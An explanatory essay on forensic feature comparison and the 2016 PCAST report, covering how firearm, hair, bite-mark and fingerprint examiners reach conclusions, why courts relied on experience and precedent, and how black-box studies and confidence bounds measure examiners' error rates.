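# Forensic feature comparison and the 2016 PCAST critique: what evidence an expert method needs before it carries authority

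## What forensic examiners compare and what a match means

In forensic feature comparison, an examiner compares an item from a crime scene with an item from a known source and judges, from the features they share, whether both came from that source. The item from the scene may be a fingerprint, a hair, a bullet, a shoeprint, a bite mark or a trace of DNA. The known item comes from a suspect, or from a suspect's gun or shoe. Crime laboratories do this work mostly for police and prosecutors, and examiners give their conclusions to juries as expert witnesses.

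Courts accepted such testimony for decades although nobody had measured how often examiners were wrong. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) criticized that practice. The report came from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the White House. PCAST held that a method based on human judgment needs tests with known answers before anyone can call it valid. Following a single comparison through a laboratory helps explain why PCAST asked for such tests.

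### One cartridge case

Suppose police pick up a spent cartridge case after a shooting and later seize a pistol from a suspect. The case is the metal shell, usually brass, that held the powder and the bullet. When a pistol fires, its firing pin dents the base of the case, and the pressure of the shot pushes that base against a steel surface called the breech face. Two small parts, the extractor and the ejector, then scrape the case as they pull it out and throw it clear. Steel is harder than brass, so each contact can leave a toolmark, the mark a harder object makes on a softer one.

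The cartridge case from the street is the questioned sample, since nobody knows which gun marked it. Cases that the laboratory fires from the seized pistol are the known samples, or test fires. *Is a Match Really a Match?*, a primer on firearm identification, reproduces FBI report wording in which the known gun is K1 and the questioned bullet is Q1.

*Standard Test Method for the Examination and Comparison of Toolmarks* (2025) describes the usual order of work. It is a proposed standard from the Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC), which drafts forensic standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The examiner first checks each item separately for usable marks. If there are any, the examiner records the item's class characteristics, the features that a manufacturer chose before making any particular gun. On a cartridge case these include the calibre,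 the shape of the firing-pin dent, the position of the extractor and ejector marks, and the general pattern on the base (parallel lines, arcs, circles or cross-hatching). If the class characteristics disagree, for example because the dent is rectangular and the pistol's firing pin is round, the examiner must report that this pistol did not fire this case, and the comparison ends.

An examiner can conclude much less from agreement at this stage, because every pistol of the same design would agree too. In an addendum to its report, PCAST (2017) illustrated this with shoes, distinguishing between concluding that a size 12 running shoe of a certain model left a print and concluding that one specific pair did. To identify a specific pistol, the examiner needs individual characteristics, which are random imperfections from cutting and finishing the metal, or from later wear, corrosion and damage.

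A factory tool can leave nearly the same flaw on a whole run of parts, so two pistols made one after the other can share fine detail that looks unique to one gun. Examiners call these shared marks subclass characteristics. OSAC lists some warning signs, such as coarse detail, evenly spaced lines and marks that run unbroken from one end of a surface to the other, and forbids an identification based on such marks. The examiner judges whether a given set of lines falls under that ban.

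The laboratory then test-fires the pistol, preferably with ammunition of the same calibre, design and composition as the questioned case. The examiner should first compare the test fires with one another to see which marks repeat from shot to shot, because a mark that appears only intermittently is a poor basis for any conclusion. The examiner then views the questioned case and a test fire side by side under a comparison microscope, which is made of two connected optical microscopes. Examiners typically start at low magnification, with slanted light that makes the ridges stand out, and increase the magnification as needed. They have to weigh differences as well as similarities.

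What comes out is one of three conclusions, on a scale that the examiners' professional association, the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, or AFTE (1992), adopted at its annual meeting:

- Identification: the same gun marked both cases. All discernible class characteristics agree, and the individual marks agree to a greater extent than marks from different tools can.
- Elimination (the Justice Department's word is exclusion): different guns marked them.
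- Inconclusive: the class characteristics agree, but the individual marks do not settle the matter.

Florida International University's course *Firearm Examiner Training* divides inconclusive answers into three kinds: some agreement of individual marks but too little for an identification, some disagreement but too little for an elimination, and marks too poor or too unstable to show either. Examiners do not all draw these lines in the same place. *A study of examiner accuracy in cartridge case comparisons. Part 2*, which reports on 218 examiners, found five patterns in how they used the scale. NIST notes that laboratories also differ in how they report inconclusive results. How to score these answers in a test is disputed, and the question comes up again with the firearm studies.

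Finally, a second examiner makes an independent comparison to verify the result.

No one in this procedure calculates how likely it is that two different pistols would leave marks this similar. Examiners declare an identification when the marks are in what AFTE's theory of identification calls "sufficient agreement", using their own judgment of what is sufficient. Under the Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Firearms/Toolmarks Discipline* (2023), a federal examiner who declares an identification is giving an opinion that the probability that the marks came from different sources is negligible. The department concedes in the same document that this is the examiner's decision and does not rest on a statistical measurement or on a comparison with all other firearms. It also bars its examiners from claiming a zero error rate, absolute certainty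 or uniqueness.

These positions are hard to reconcile. An opinion that a probability is negligible is still an opinion about a probability, and it is hard to see what supports it if nobody has counted how often different guns produce marks this similar. PCAST had already said that experts should never claim "negligible" error rates in court. It also cited Judge John Potter's remark in an early DNA case, in 1991, that without a probability, jurors who hear that two patterns match cannot tell whether the pattern is as common as a picture with two eyes or as unique as the Mona Lisa.

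### Hair and bite marks

Hair examiners also use a microscope, to compare the features of a questioned hair with those of hairs from a known person. In a 1974 study by Gaudette and Keeping that PCAST reviewed, the examiner scored each head hair in 23 categories, with 96 possible values in total. Hairs from a single head differ from one another, so the examiner compares one hair with a person's range of hairs, and that hair may also fall within other people's ranges. For that reason the Justice Department, while defending the method in 2016, accepted that microscopic comparison alone cannot identify a person. It can at most place someone in a group of possible sources, and no study had determined how large such a group is.

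A bite mark examiner, usually a dentist, first decides whether the injury is a bite. If it is, the examiner takes photographs or impressions of the wound and of the suspect's teeth and compares them. The examiner can conclude that the suspect's teeth are excluded, that they cannot be excluded, or that the comparison is inconclusive. The field's written standards left the examiner to decide how much similarity was enough. Skin is also a much worse recording surface than a brass cartridge case because it stretches and swells, often during a struggle. A dentist cannot recreate the conditions of an assault the way a laboratory can nearly recreate those of a shooting by test-firing the pistol.

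### Judgment, measurement and error

PCAST classifies comparison methods by how much they depend on the examiner's judgment. In an objective method, every step is defined in enough standardized, quantifiable detail that a machine could carry it out, or a person using little or no judgment. In a subjective method, some key step depends on judgment, such as which features to select or whether two sets of them are similar enough. PCAST gives drunkenness as an example of a question that moved from subjective to objective methods. Courts once relied on police officers' descriptions of a suspect's behaviour and the smell of alcohol, until chemists developed tests to measure alcohol levels.

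Firearm comparison could also become objective. In a 2012 experiment that PCAST describes, Weller and colleagues used three-dimensional microscope data from 90 cartridge cases fired from 10 pistol slides to compute a similarity score for every pair. The scores for same-gun pairs did not overlap with those for different-gun pairs. Ten slides is a small sample, but an objective method would need a score of this kind and a fixed threshold. Ordinary casework has no such threshold. Firearm, hair and bite-mark comparison, as examiners have practised them, are all subjective.

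Examiners may still be accurate, since people can be very good at tasks they cannot write down as rules. But the deciding step happens in the examiner's head, so nobody can establish accuracy by checking the steps one at a time. An outsider can check the examiner's answers, but only by knowing the correct ones.

Ground truth is the correct answer to a test problem, known independently of the method being tested. A researcher who buys pistols, fires them and records which gun produced which cartridge case has ground truth. Crime laboratories seldom have it, so if an examiner wrongly links a cartridge case to a suspect's pistol, ordinary casework may never reveal the mistake. Examiners may therefore get very little feedback over a career of thousands of comparisons.

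When researchers know the true source of each sample, they can measure two rates. Sensitivity is the share of same-source comparisons that examiners correctly declare a match. The false positive rate is the share of different-source comparisons that they wrongly declare a match. Both are necessary, because an examiner could achieve perfect sensitivity by calling everything a match, or avoid all false positives by never declaring one. A wrong match counts as an error even if the examiner followed every instruction, since two guns may by chance mark brass in much the same way. With a subjective method, there is no way to separate such coincidences from examiners' mistakes, so a test has to count them together.

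The test of cartridge-case comparison that PCAST considered the best available in 2016 was run by the Ames Laboratory, a national laboratory in Iowa. Examiners reached a definite conclusion in 1,443 comparisons of cartridge cases fired from different guns, and wrongly declared a match in 22 of them. The false positive rate was 1.5 percent of definite conclusions, or 1.01 percent when inconclusive answers are included in the total.

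### How often a declared match is right

The false positive rate is how often examiners declare a match when the guns are known to be different. A jury needs to know how likely it is that the guns are different when an examiner has declared a match. Working that out also requires the prior, which is the probability, before the examination, that this was the gun. A false positive rate of 1.5 percent therefore does not mean there is a 98.5 percent chance that the examiner has the right gun.

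This example combines the 1.5 percent false-positive rate from the Ames test with a sensitivity of 95 percent and a prior of 1 in 100, both invented for illustration. The false-positive rate and the sensitivity exclude inconclusive answers. In 20,000 such comparisons, the suspect's pistol is the right one in 200 and the wrong one in 19,800.

- Correct matches: 0.95 × 200 = 190
- False matches: 0.015 × 19,800 = 297
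- Share of declared matches that are correct: 190 / (190 + 297) = 0.39

So a declared match is right about 39 percent of the time. PCAST gives the same calculation as a formula. The Bayes factor is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 0.95 / 0.015, or about 63.3. The prior odds against a common source are 0.99 / 0.01, or 99. The chance that a declared match is correct is the Bayes factor divided by the sum of the Bayes factor and those odds, 63.3 / (63.3 + 99), or about 0.39.

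The match in this example raised the chance that this was the gun from 1 percent to 39 percent. That is a great deal of evidence, but not nearly enough to convict anyone on its own.

In a 1978 study that PCAST reviewed, Gaudette gave each of three trainee examiners one hair and asked them to find any matches among 100 reference hairs from 100 people. Together they declared six matches, three of which were correct. The false positive rate over the 300 comparisons was only 1 percent, yet half of the declared matches were wrong, because each trainee had 99 chances to make a false match and only one to make a true match.

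Police usually have some reason to send in a particular pistol, so a prior of 1 in 100 will often be too low. If the other evidence already gives a 50 percent chance that this was the gun, then with the same error rates a reported match would be correct about 98 percent of the time. But if someone found the pistol by searching a large database for similar marks, the prior may be far lower than 1 in 100. PCAST acknowledges that people will disagree about the prior and that many jurors may not follow the calculation, and it notes that some commentators would rather give jurors the measured rates and let them decide how much weight to give the match.

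Either way, someone has to supply the rates, and jurors do not seem to guess them well. In an online experiment by the legal scholar Jonathan Koehler, which PCAST cites, mock jurors put the chance that an experienced examiner would wrongly match two people's hair, or two people's bite marks, at about 1 in a million. With the same prior of 1 in 100 and sensitivity of 95 percent, cutting the false positive rate from 1.5 percent to 1 in 1,000 raises the share of matches that are correct from 39 percent to 91 percent.

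The prior probability changes from case to case and depends on evidence the examiner should not be judging. Error rates describe how examiners perform on a particular kind of problem, and they can be measured. Examiners' training and confidence, the fine detail visible under the microscope, and the courts' long acceptance of the method may all bear on whether to trust a declared match, but none of them shows how often examiners are right.

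## How experience, uniqueness claims and precedent stood in for testing

American judges who admitted testimony about matches had no error rates to rely on, so they needed other reasons to trust it. In *People v. Marx* (1975), California's first bite-mark case, the state's Court of Appeal was unusually open about its reasons, conceding how little science supported the evidence.

### The bite in People v. Marx

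Walter Marx rented a weekend room from an elderly woman, Lovey Benovsky. In February 1974 someone strangled her, and the coroner noticed an oval wound on her nose that he took for tooth marks. Investigators did not take an impression of the wound until late March, when they exhumed her body in Texas.

Three dentists compared the wound with casts of Marx's teeth and testified that Marx had made the bite. One of them, Gerald Felando, said so "without a doubt". They agreed on 17 identifying features. Reidar Sognnaes, the most senior of the three, said that 12 ordinary features were enough for an identification, or fewer if some were extraordinary. Nobody gave a figure for how many other people's teeth would have fitted as well. The third dentist, Gerald Vale, had discussed probabilities in general terms with a mathematician and become convinced that the number of possibilities was very large.

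The appeal judges accepted that there was no established science of identifying people from bite marks and that they had no evidence of systematic experiments, though Vale had experimented for this case by pressing the casts of Marx's teeth into a police officer's arm and nose.

All this should have been a problem under the Frye rule, named after a 1923 ruling on lie detectors, which requires that a technique be generally accepted in its field. The court decided that the rule did not settle the matter. The judges understood Frye as protecting a judge or jury from having to take an expert's hypothesis on faith, as they must when a polygrapher interprets marks on a graph. The trial judge, who sat without a jury, had seen the models, X-rays and slides and could check for himself that the bite marks followed the irregularities in Marx's teeth. The dentists had also relied on established techniques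 such as X-rays, microscopy and photography.

This argument has some merit, since a resemblance that anyone can inspect is harder to fake than a reading only the expert can interpret. But the judge could verify only that the teeth and the wound looked alike. He could not check how many other people's teeth would have resembled the wound just as closely, and for that he depended on the dentists as completely as he would have depended on a polygrapher. Clear images from microscopes and X-rays do not answer that question either. PCAST later rejected the same reasoning in general terms, pointing to Judge Potter's remark about the Mona Lisa.

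*Identification From Bitemarks*, a 2014 treatise chapter, reports that in numerous cases forensic dentists have disagreed about even the first step, deciding whether a mark was a bite.

The wound in *Marx* was exceptional. Vale called it the clearest bite mark he had ever seen and said he had refused to testify about earlier ones because they lacked detail. The trial judge remarked that he might have had a reasonable doubt on the bite mark alone, and he convicted Marx of voluntary manslaughter on all the evidence together. Vale, Sognnaes and colleagues (1976) claimed only that bite marks may be informative "under favorable circumstances" in their paper on the case, *Unusual Three-Dimensional Bite Mark Evidence in a Homicide Case*.

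### How one ruling supported the next

The precedent outlasted these qualifications. CSIDDS's *Bitemark Case Law* (2014), a critic's compilation, lists 25 appeal rulings, beginning with *Marx*, in which judges rejected challenges to bite-mark evidence. In *People v. Milone*, a 1976 Illinois murder case, two dentists said the defendant had made the bite, while three others excluded him and doubted that the injury was a bite mark. The trial judge convicted him. In 1989 a Michigan court found that scientists had generally accepted bite-mark evidence. The Michigan Courts' *Bite-Mark Evidence* tells judges that the expert used most often in the state's courts was later discredited.

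People also came to misremember what *Marx* had decided. An American Academy of Forensic Sciences conference abstract (AAFS, 2005) describes it as the original bite-mark case admitted under the Frye rule, but the court had admitted the evidence by holding that Frye's test was not decisive. Morgan (2024), in *Once Bitten, Courts Aren't Shy About Using Bitemark Testimony Again and Again*, wrote that the precedent still stood and that no American court had ruled bite marks inadmissible.

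Precedent can stand in for testing without any judge being careless. An appeal court usually asks whether the trial judge made a permissible choice on the record in that case, which is a much weaker question than whether the method works. But once the court publishes its ruling, the next prosecutor can cite it as a sign that the method is accepted. After twenty rulings, twenty courts appear to have examined the method, though the later ones may only have relied on the earlier ones.

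Bloomberg Law's *Toward a More Critical Application of Daubert in Criminal Cases* cites two federal appeal rulings, from 2001 and 2003, as examples of the view that courts should admit fingerprint evidence because they always have. PCAST, whose review also covered firearms, hair and bite marks, concluded that people had historically assumed the validity of most comparison methods without establishing it, and that many courts still relied on precedents from before the problems came to light. Writing from within the field in a 2012 paper that PCAST quotes, Petraco and colleagues acknowledged that courts had used toolmark evidence for decades without statistical proof to independently support examiners' conclusions.

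Relying on precedent is reasonable, because courts try to treat like cases alike and cannot re-examine every method at every trial. But precedent adds nothing to the evidence the first court had, which in *Marx* was confident testimony from three dentists and a striking resemblance.

### What an examiner learns from casework

Examiners mostly appeal to experience. *Foundational Overview of Firearm and Toolmark Identification as a Science*, which sets out the firearm examiners' case, claims that a properly trained and competent examiner can trace a toolmark to its tool "with great accuracy". A leading textbook on shoeprints, which PCAST quotes, allows an experienced examiner to identify a shoe from a single random flaw if, in the examiner's opinion, that flaw would not occur on another shoe. PCAST commented that a positive identification then depends on the examiner being positive about it.

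Experience teaches people a lot in many jobs, and PCAST agreed that a surgeon may judge from experience whether another surgeon acted properly. But finding out how often two different guns leave similar marks requires marks whose true source is known.

Casework seldom supplies that. An examiner may report a wrong match to detectives who already suspect the gun's owner. The report may help to convict him, and the conviction then looks like evidence that the match was right. The error would come to light only if somebody reopened the question with better evidence. In *United States v. Baines* (2009), a fingerprint case, the federal appeal court for the Tenth Circuit observed that defence lawyers can rarely afford independent experts and that the legal system puts obstacles in the way of review after conviction. The laboratory's own check may not help much. In *Baines* the second examiner received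 the first one's notes and markings, and the first examiner admitted that this was not an independent identification.

A thousand matches that nobody corrected will therefore feel much like a thousand correct ones.

Of the dentists in *Marx*, Sognnaes had worked on the identification of Hitler's remains, and Felando had identified victims of an airline crash. That work involves comparing teeth with dental records, which is a different task from comparing teeth with a wound in skin. The court recognized the difference but largely set it aside.

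Training and certification have the same weakness. A course can teach every trainee to apply a method the same way even if it does not work. By 1988 forensic dentists had guidelines with a scoring sheet that gave points for features such as the size and position of teeth. Vale, who estimated that he had testified in 46 bite-mark cases, told the *Los Angeles Times* (1988) that a dentist who used the guidelines could reliably testify "to a medical and dental certainty" that a suspect had made a mark. But a high score means little until someone has measured how often suspects who did not make the mark also receive one.

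A certification exam could provide some of the missing evidence if its problems had known answers and were as hard as real cases. PCAST quotes the president of the leading American company that sells such tests as saying that "easy tests are favored by the community."

### One error in 11 million

The boldest claim from experience came from Stephen Meagher, an FBI fingerprint specialist, at a hearing in *Baines*. He testified that the method itself had a zero error rate and that only individual practitioners made mistakes. He added that the FBI made about a million identifications a year and had made about one erroneous identification every 11 years, which works out to one error in 11 million.

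Meagher counted only the errors that the FBI knew about. His figure would be right if every error came to light. If only one error in a thousand did, the same record would mean 1,000 errors in 11 million identifications, or 1 in 11,000. If one in ten thousand did, the rate would be 1 in 1,100. The testimony included no evidence of what share of errors came to light, and on cross-examination Meagher said that the FBI had no statistics for calculating its analysts' error rates.

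The figures also lacked the denominator that a false positive rate requires, which is the number of comparisons between prints from different people. Meagher counted identifications, the government spoke of 11 million comparisons, and the court wrote of 11 million cases.

Meagher had also cited a published exercise at the same hearing, in which 92 participants made 5,861 identifications. Two were wrong, though a second examiner caught both errors. The error rate before checking was about 1 in 2,900, more than 3,700 times the rate he gave for the FBI's casework. When the FBI Laboratory later ran a large test with known answers, examiners made 6 false matches in 3,628 definite conclusions about prints from different fingers, or about 1 in 600. These figures measure somewhat different things, and a test may be harder than ordinary casework, but a gap of several thousandfold is much easier to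 explain by undiscovered errors than by unusually easy cases.

The Tenth Circuit acknowledged that there may have been mistaken identifications "that never came to light", but still concluded that the known error rate was impressively low and strongly supported admitting the evidence. The defence had not directly challenged the figure, but it had cited Simon Cole's *More Than Zero*, a 2005 study that describes 22 known fingerprint misidentifications.

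This reasoning persisted even after the FBI's test. In *United States v. Love* (2011), the judge treated a supervisor's recollection of past errors and the outcome of occasional complaints as evidence that the real error rate was much lower than the 0.1 percent found in the test. The legal blog For-Sci-Law (2012) objected that such recollections show very little when there is no mechanism for uncovering errors in routine cases.

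### Uniqueness

Examiners in several fields also argue from the uniqueness of the objects they compare. Guidance for firearm examiners, quoted by PCAST, states that "all objects are unique to themselves and thus can be differentiated from one another." Bite-mark analysts assume that everyone's front teeth are unique and that skin records this uniqueness accurately. They could cite published work, such as a 1984 calculation that dentition is unique.

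The first half of the firearm examiners' sentence is probably true, at least at a fine enough scale, but the conclusion after "thus" does not follow from it. Two pistols can differ in ways that leave no trace on a particular cartridge case, or that an examiner misses. PCAST gives the example of a 2012 study of 39 pairs of running shoes of the same model and size, all worn by one runner. The researcher put polish on the soles, had the runner make careful prints on paper, and found small differences between the pairs. Those differences do not show whether an examiner could pick the right pair from a smeared print at a crime scene.

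The fingerprint evidence in *Baines* had the same gap. The FBI had asked law enforcement agencies across the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whether they had ever found two people with the same fingerprint, and none had. It had also commissioned a computer comparison of 50,000 prints, each against all the others. But Baines disputed whether examiners could reliably match the partial prints that people leave on objects, not whether fingerprints are unique. Those partial prints show, on average, only about a fifth of a full print. The computer study tried to imitate them by cropping full prints, but another federal appeal court had found the cropped prints a poor approximation of real partial ones.

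A feature does not have to be unique to be useful evidence. If one person in a thousand has it, it can be very useful, provided that the jury knows how rare it is.

### The Theory of Identification

The firearm examiners' association, AFTE, tried to put the examiner's judgment on a firmer footing. Florida International University's Global Forensic and Justice Center dates the formal statement to 1985. The current version, AFTE's *Theory of Identification as it Relates to Toolmarks* (2011), includes changes to account for subclass characteristics, the marks that a factory tool can leave on a whole run of guns. Its argument goes as follows:

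1. An examiner may conclude that two marks have a common origin when their surface contours are in "sufficient agreement".
2. Agreement is significant when it exceeds the best agreement known between marks from different tools and is consistent with the agreement known between marks from the same tool.
3. To call the agreement sufficient means that the likelihood of another tool having made the mark is so remote as to be "a practical impossibility".
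4. The interpretation is subjective, rests on scientific principles, and draws on the examiner's training and experience.

PCAST objected that the standard for declaring a common origin is circular. An examiner may declare a common origin when agreement is sufficient, and agreement is sufficient when the examiner considers another origin practically impossible. When PCAST raised the problem with the FBI Laboratory, the laboratory gave another circular answer, that practical impossibility "is the certitude that exists when there is sufficient agreement".

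Defenders of the theory can point out that its second step refers to something outside the examiner's conviction. Researchers have long studied tools made consecutively in the same factory, whose marks should be the easiest to confuse, and those studies show how similar marks from different tools can be. Replying to a critic in a piece on AFTE's website (AFTE, 2024), the firearm examiner Ronald Nichols described a scientific theory as a hypothesis that has withstood many experiments, and complained that the critic had attacked the field without citing its theory.

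Each examiner applies the second step with a private threshold. According to the Florida International University course, sufficient agreement depends partly on the best known non-match in the examiner's own experience, meaning the closest agreement the examiner has seen between marks from different guns. An examiner who has seen fifty such pairs will probably have a lower threshold than one who has seen five thousand, and neither can look the threshold up or show it to a jury. Even if examiners shared a threshold, they would still not know how often new pairs from different guns exceed it.

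PCAST replied to arguments like Nichols's that AFTE's statement is a claim about what examiners can do, not a scientific theory that explains something about nature. The way to check such a claim is to test the examiners.

### What the National Research Council found in 2009

Congress had by then asked for an outside review, and in February 2009 a committee of the National Academies' National Research Council published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. Its main scientific conclusion, quoted in *Flawed Forensics* (Wethal, 2009), was that apart from nuclear DNA analysis "no forensic method has been rigorously shown" to connect evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty.

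The committee found that nobody had done the work needed to support the claims examiners were making in court. It did not find that every other method fails, and a method that cannot single out one person may still narrow the field. The press release, reproduced in Federal Criminal Defense Investigator's *National Academy of Sciences Report Released* (2009), described a shortage of peer-reviewed studies establishing the scientific basis and reliability of many methods. It also noted a lack of rigorous mandatory certification and of strong standards for analysing and reporting evidence. According to a 2010 paper by the forensic dentists Pretty and Sweet, which PCAST quotes, the committee wanted research to show whether bite mark comparisons had probative value, and raised the possibility of using them only to exclude suspects.

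The International Association for Identification, a professional body for forensic examiners, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee a month after the report came out. It said that a great deal of empirical evidence supported its members' comparisons, but conceded that "independent validation has been lacking."

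## PCAST's demand for foundational validity and the replies to it

In 2015, following the National Research Council's harsh 2009 report, President Barack Obama asked PCAST what else scientists could do to make sure that forensic evidence in American courts was valid. PCAST's chairs were John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Eric Lander, director of the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre. Lander also led the six-member group that prepared PCAST's report. The other five were a physicist, two computer scientists, a geologist and an industrial executive, and none of the six worked for a crime laboratory.

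PCAST did take advice from people who knew the field. The FBI Laboratory and many individual examiners gave it information, and nine current or former federal judges and two statisticians sat on a panel of advisers. PCAST also collected more than 2,000 papers.

PCAST left judges to decide what juries could hear. Federal rules of evidence required expert testimony to rest on "reliable principles and methods" that the expert had "reliably applied" to the case, so judges had to decide what counted as reliable. PCAST offered a scientific definition for each half of the rule.

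### Two kinds of validity

The first half corresponds to foundational validity. A method has it when empirical studies have shown that the method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate. PCAST calls a method repeatable if an examiner who sees the same samples again reaches the same result, and reproducible if different examiners reach the same result. It is accurate if examiners are right both about samples that share a source and about samples that do not. Studies must measure how often each of these happens, and the rates must suit the method's intended use.

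Validity as applied concerns a particular examiner's work in a particular case. Tests must have measured how often the examiner is right, and other scientists must be able to review the procedures and laboratory notes. In court, the examiner should report the false positive rate and sensitivity found in studies of the method, show that the samples in those studies resembled those in the case, and claim no more than the studies support.

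DNA analysis shows why both foundational validity and validity as applied are needed. The chance that two people share a full DNA profile is tiny, and the method is foundationally valid. But a technician who swaps two tubes or contaminates a sample can still wrongly implicate a defendant, and PCAST warned that such errors may be hundreds of times more common than coincidental matches.

### Why examiners' judgment needs a black-box study

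Researchers can establish the foundational validity of an objective method one step at a time. For DNA from one person, they can check how accurately a laboratory reads the profile, apply a fixed rule for what counts as a match, and estimate from population databases how rare the profile is. A subjective method has no fixed steps to check, so PCAST treated it as a "black box" in the examiner's head. Researchers test such a method with black-box studies, in which they give many examiners many problems with known answers and count the mistakes.

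FBI scientists have also studied how examiners reach their decisions, in what they call white-box studies. These studies can explain mistakes and suggest ways to avoid them, but they do not measure how often examiners declare a match between samples from different sources. PCAST therefore would not accept them as a replacement for studies that do.

### The six criteria

A badly designed test can make a poor method look good. PCAST listed six criteria for a study that is meant to establish foundational validity:

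1. The study must include many examiners and a large collection of samples like those in real cases. A test with clean, complete fingerprints says little about smudged fragments. For biological features, the samples must also cover the relevant populations, because some features are more common in one ethnic group than in another.
2. Neither the examiners nor the people they deal with during the study may have any information about the correct answers. Someone who knows the answer can give it away without meaning to.
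3. The researchers must settle the design and the analysis in advance. Otherwise they could look at the results first and then find a reason to discard the embarrassing ones. Drug regulators impose the same discipline on clinical trials.
4. People with no stake in the outcome must conduct or oversee the study. A drug company may pay for a trial of its product, but independent researchers carry it out.
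5. Other scientists must have access to the data, software and results, so that they can look for errors and redo the calculations.
6. Separate groups must carry out several studies and reach similar conclusions. A single result may be due to luck, or to something unusual about the samples or the people who volunteered.

### What to tell the jury about errors

Suppose examiners compare 100 pairs from different sources and never declare a false match. Telling a jury that the false positive rate is zero would be misleading, because examiners who were wrong on average once in every 50 such comparisons would still have about a 13 percent chance of getting through 100 without a mistake.

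PCAST wanted juries to hear the upper 95 percent confidence bound, which is roughly the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

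- For 10 tests without an error, the bound is 26 percent.
- For 25 tests, it is 11 percent.
- For 100 tests, it is 3 percent.

For large n the bound is close to 3/n. Showing that a method errs less than once in 1,000 comparisons therefore takes about 3,000 comparisons without a mistake. To support the FBI's old figure of one error in 11 million, examiners would have to complete about 33 million test comparisons without a false match.

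If examiners do make mistakes, the calculation is longer, but the bound is still the error rate at which there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing so few errors. Statisticians have several formulas for this. For 100 tests without an error, they give bounds from 1.9 to 3.2 percent, and PCAST considered any of the formulas acceptable. All of them treat the tests as independent. In practice, one examiner answers many questions, and several examiners may misjudge the same deceptive pair, so the real uncertainty can be larger than the calculated uncertainty.

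PCAST's second rule is to calculate the false positive rate from definite conclusions only. It gave the example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive results, 10 false matches and no correct answers in 1,000 tests. Including the inconclusive results gives a false positive rate of only 1 percent, even though every definite conclusion was wrong. Prosecutors normally bring a match to court because the examiner reached a conclusion, so the jury needs to know how often conclusions are wrong.

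Both rules make the method look worse than the alternatives would. PCAST chose them because underestimating the false positive rate can help to convict an innocent person. It also said that a reliable method's false positive rate should "certainly" be below 5 percent, and perhaps well below it.

### The seven verdicts

PCAST evaluated six methods in full. For the seventh, hair comparison, it at first reviewed only the papers the Justice Department had cited to defend the method, then gave a broader verdict in its 2017 addendum.

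| Method | Foundationally valid? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture of two | Yes | Researchers have measured the reliability of each step |
| DNA from mixtures of three or more people | No, if examiners rely on judgment; yes for some software, within limits | Tests support the software for three-person mixtures in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA |
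| Bite marks | No, and far from it | No appropriate black-box study; false positive rates typically above 10 percent in the studies that exist |
| Latent fingerprints | Yes | Two black-box studies, with upper bounds of 1 in 306 and 1 in 18 |
| Firearms | Not yet | One appropriate black-box study, with an upper bound of 1 in 46 |
| Footwear (linking a print to a specific shoe) | No | No appropriate black-box study |
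| Hair under the microscope | No | No study that establishes validity or estimates reliability |

A "no" in this table means that the evidence was missing when PCAST looked for it, so some of these methods might later pass. PCAST was pessimistic only about bite-mark analysis, and advised the government against spending much money on trying to validate it.

### How fingerprint comparison passed

A latent fingerprint is a print left on an object, and it is often partial or smudged. The examiner picks out features, such as places where a ridge splits in two, and looks for them in a clear print taken from a known person. Examiners had no common rule for how many features must agree. An expert group reported in 2012 that some wanted eight or twelve and others used no fixed number. Fingerprint comparison is therefore subjective, although the Justice Department called it "infallible" in 1984.

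Early studies were too small or otherwise unsuited to measuring how often examiners make false matches. In a 1996 paper that PCAST reviewed, Evett and Williams described a test of 130 experienced examiners in England and Wales. None of them made a false match, but only one of the ten pairs came from different people. The surviving record does not show how many examiners excluded that pair and how many called it inconclusive, so nobody can calculate the confidence bound on the false-match rate. In a 2009 pilot study with six examiners, Langenburg obtained only 15 definite conclusions about prints from different sources. One was a false match that looked like a clerical error. Even without it, the upper bound on the false-match rate was 19 percent.

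In the FBI Laboratory's study, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) had 169 examiners each compare about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs of varying quality. The examiners made 6 false matches, about 1 in 600 definite conclusions about prints from different fingers, which put the upper bound on the false-match rate at 1 in 306. The researchers retested the examiners seven months later to see whether they would repeat their decisions.

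PCAST's second study came from a police laboratory in Florida. *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) tested the standard procedure of analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification (ACE-V). The best estimate of the false positive rate was 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18.

These results support fingerprint comparison less clearly than the table suggests. The two estimates differ by a factor of 25, although PCAST pointed to problems with the studies that may account for some of the gap. An upper bound of 1 in 18, or 5.6 percent, is above PCAST's own ceiling. The FBI and the Miami-Dade police both employ fingerprint examiners, so it is hard to say that either had no stake in the outcome. If PCAST had applied its fourth and sixth criteria strictly, it could have withheld its approval. A critic might call the approval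 inconsistent, since firearm comparison failed for having only one good study.

Still, a court that hears fingerprint evidence can now consider measured error rates, and even the lower of the two rates shows that the method is far from infallible.

A recent repeat, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025), examined a harder situation. It analysed 14,224 responses from a 2022 test whose known prints came from searches of the FBI's fingerprint database. Such a search looks for the prints that most resemble the latent one, so even the wrong candidates may look convincing. The study assigned 100 pairs to each of 156 examiners and made their responses public (To and Cuellar, 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*), so outsiders can recalculate the results, as PCAST's fifth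 criterion requires.

### The Justice Department's objections

The Justice Department runs the FBI Laboratory and employs the federal prosecutors who present the lab's findings in court. Within days of the PCAST report's release, The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016) reported that the department did not intend to follow the recommendations and that the FBI had called the report "erroneous" and "overbroad".

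The department specifically complained that PCAST had overlooked "numerous published research studies" that seemed to meet its criteria. The charge was serious because a review of 2,000 papers can miss some, and a few good studies would have been enough to overturn several of the verdicts.

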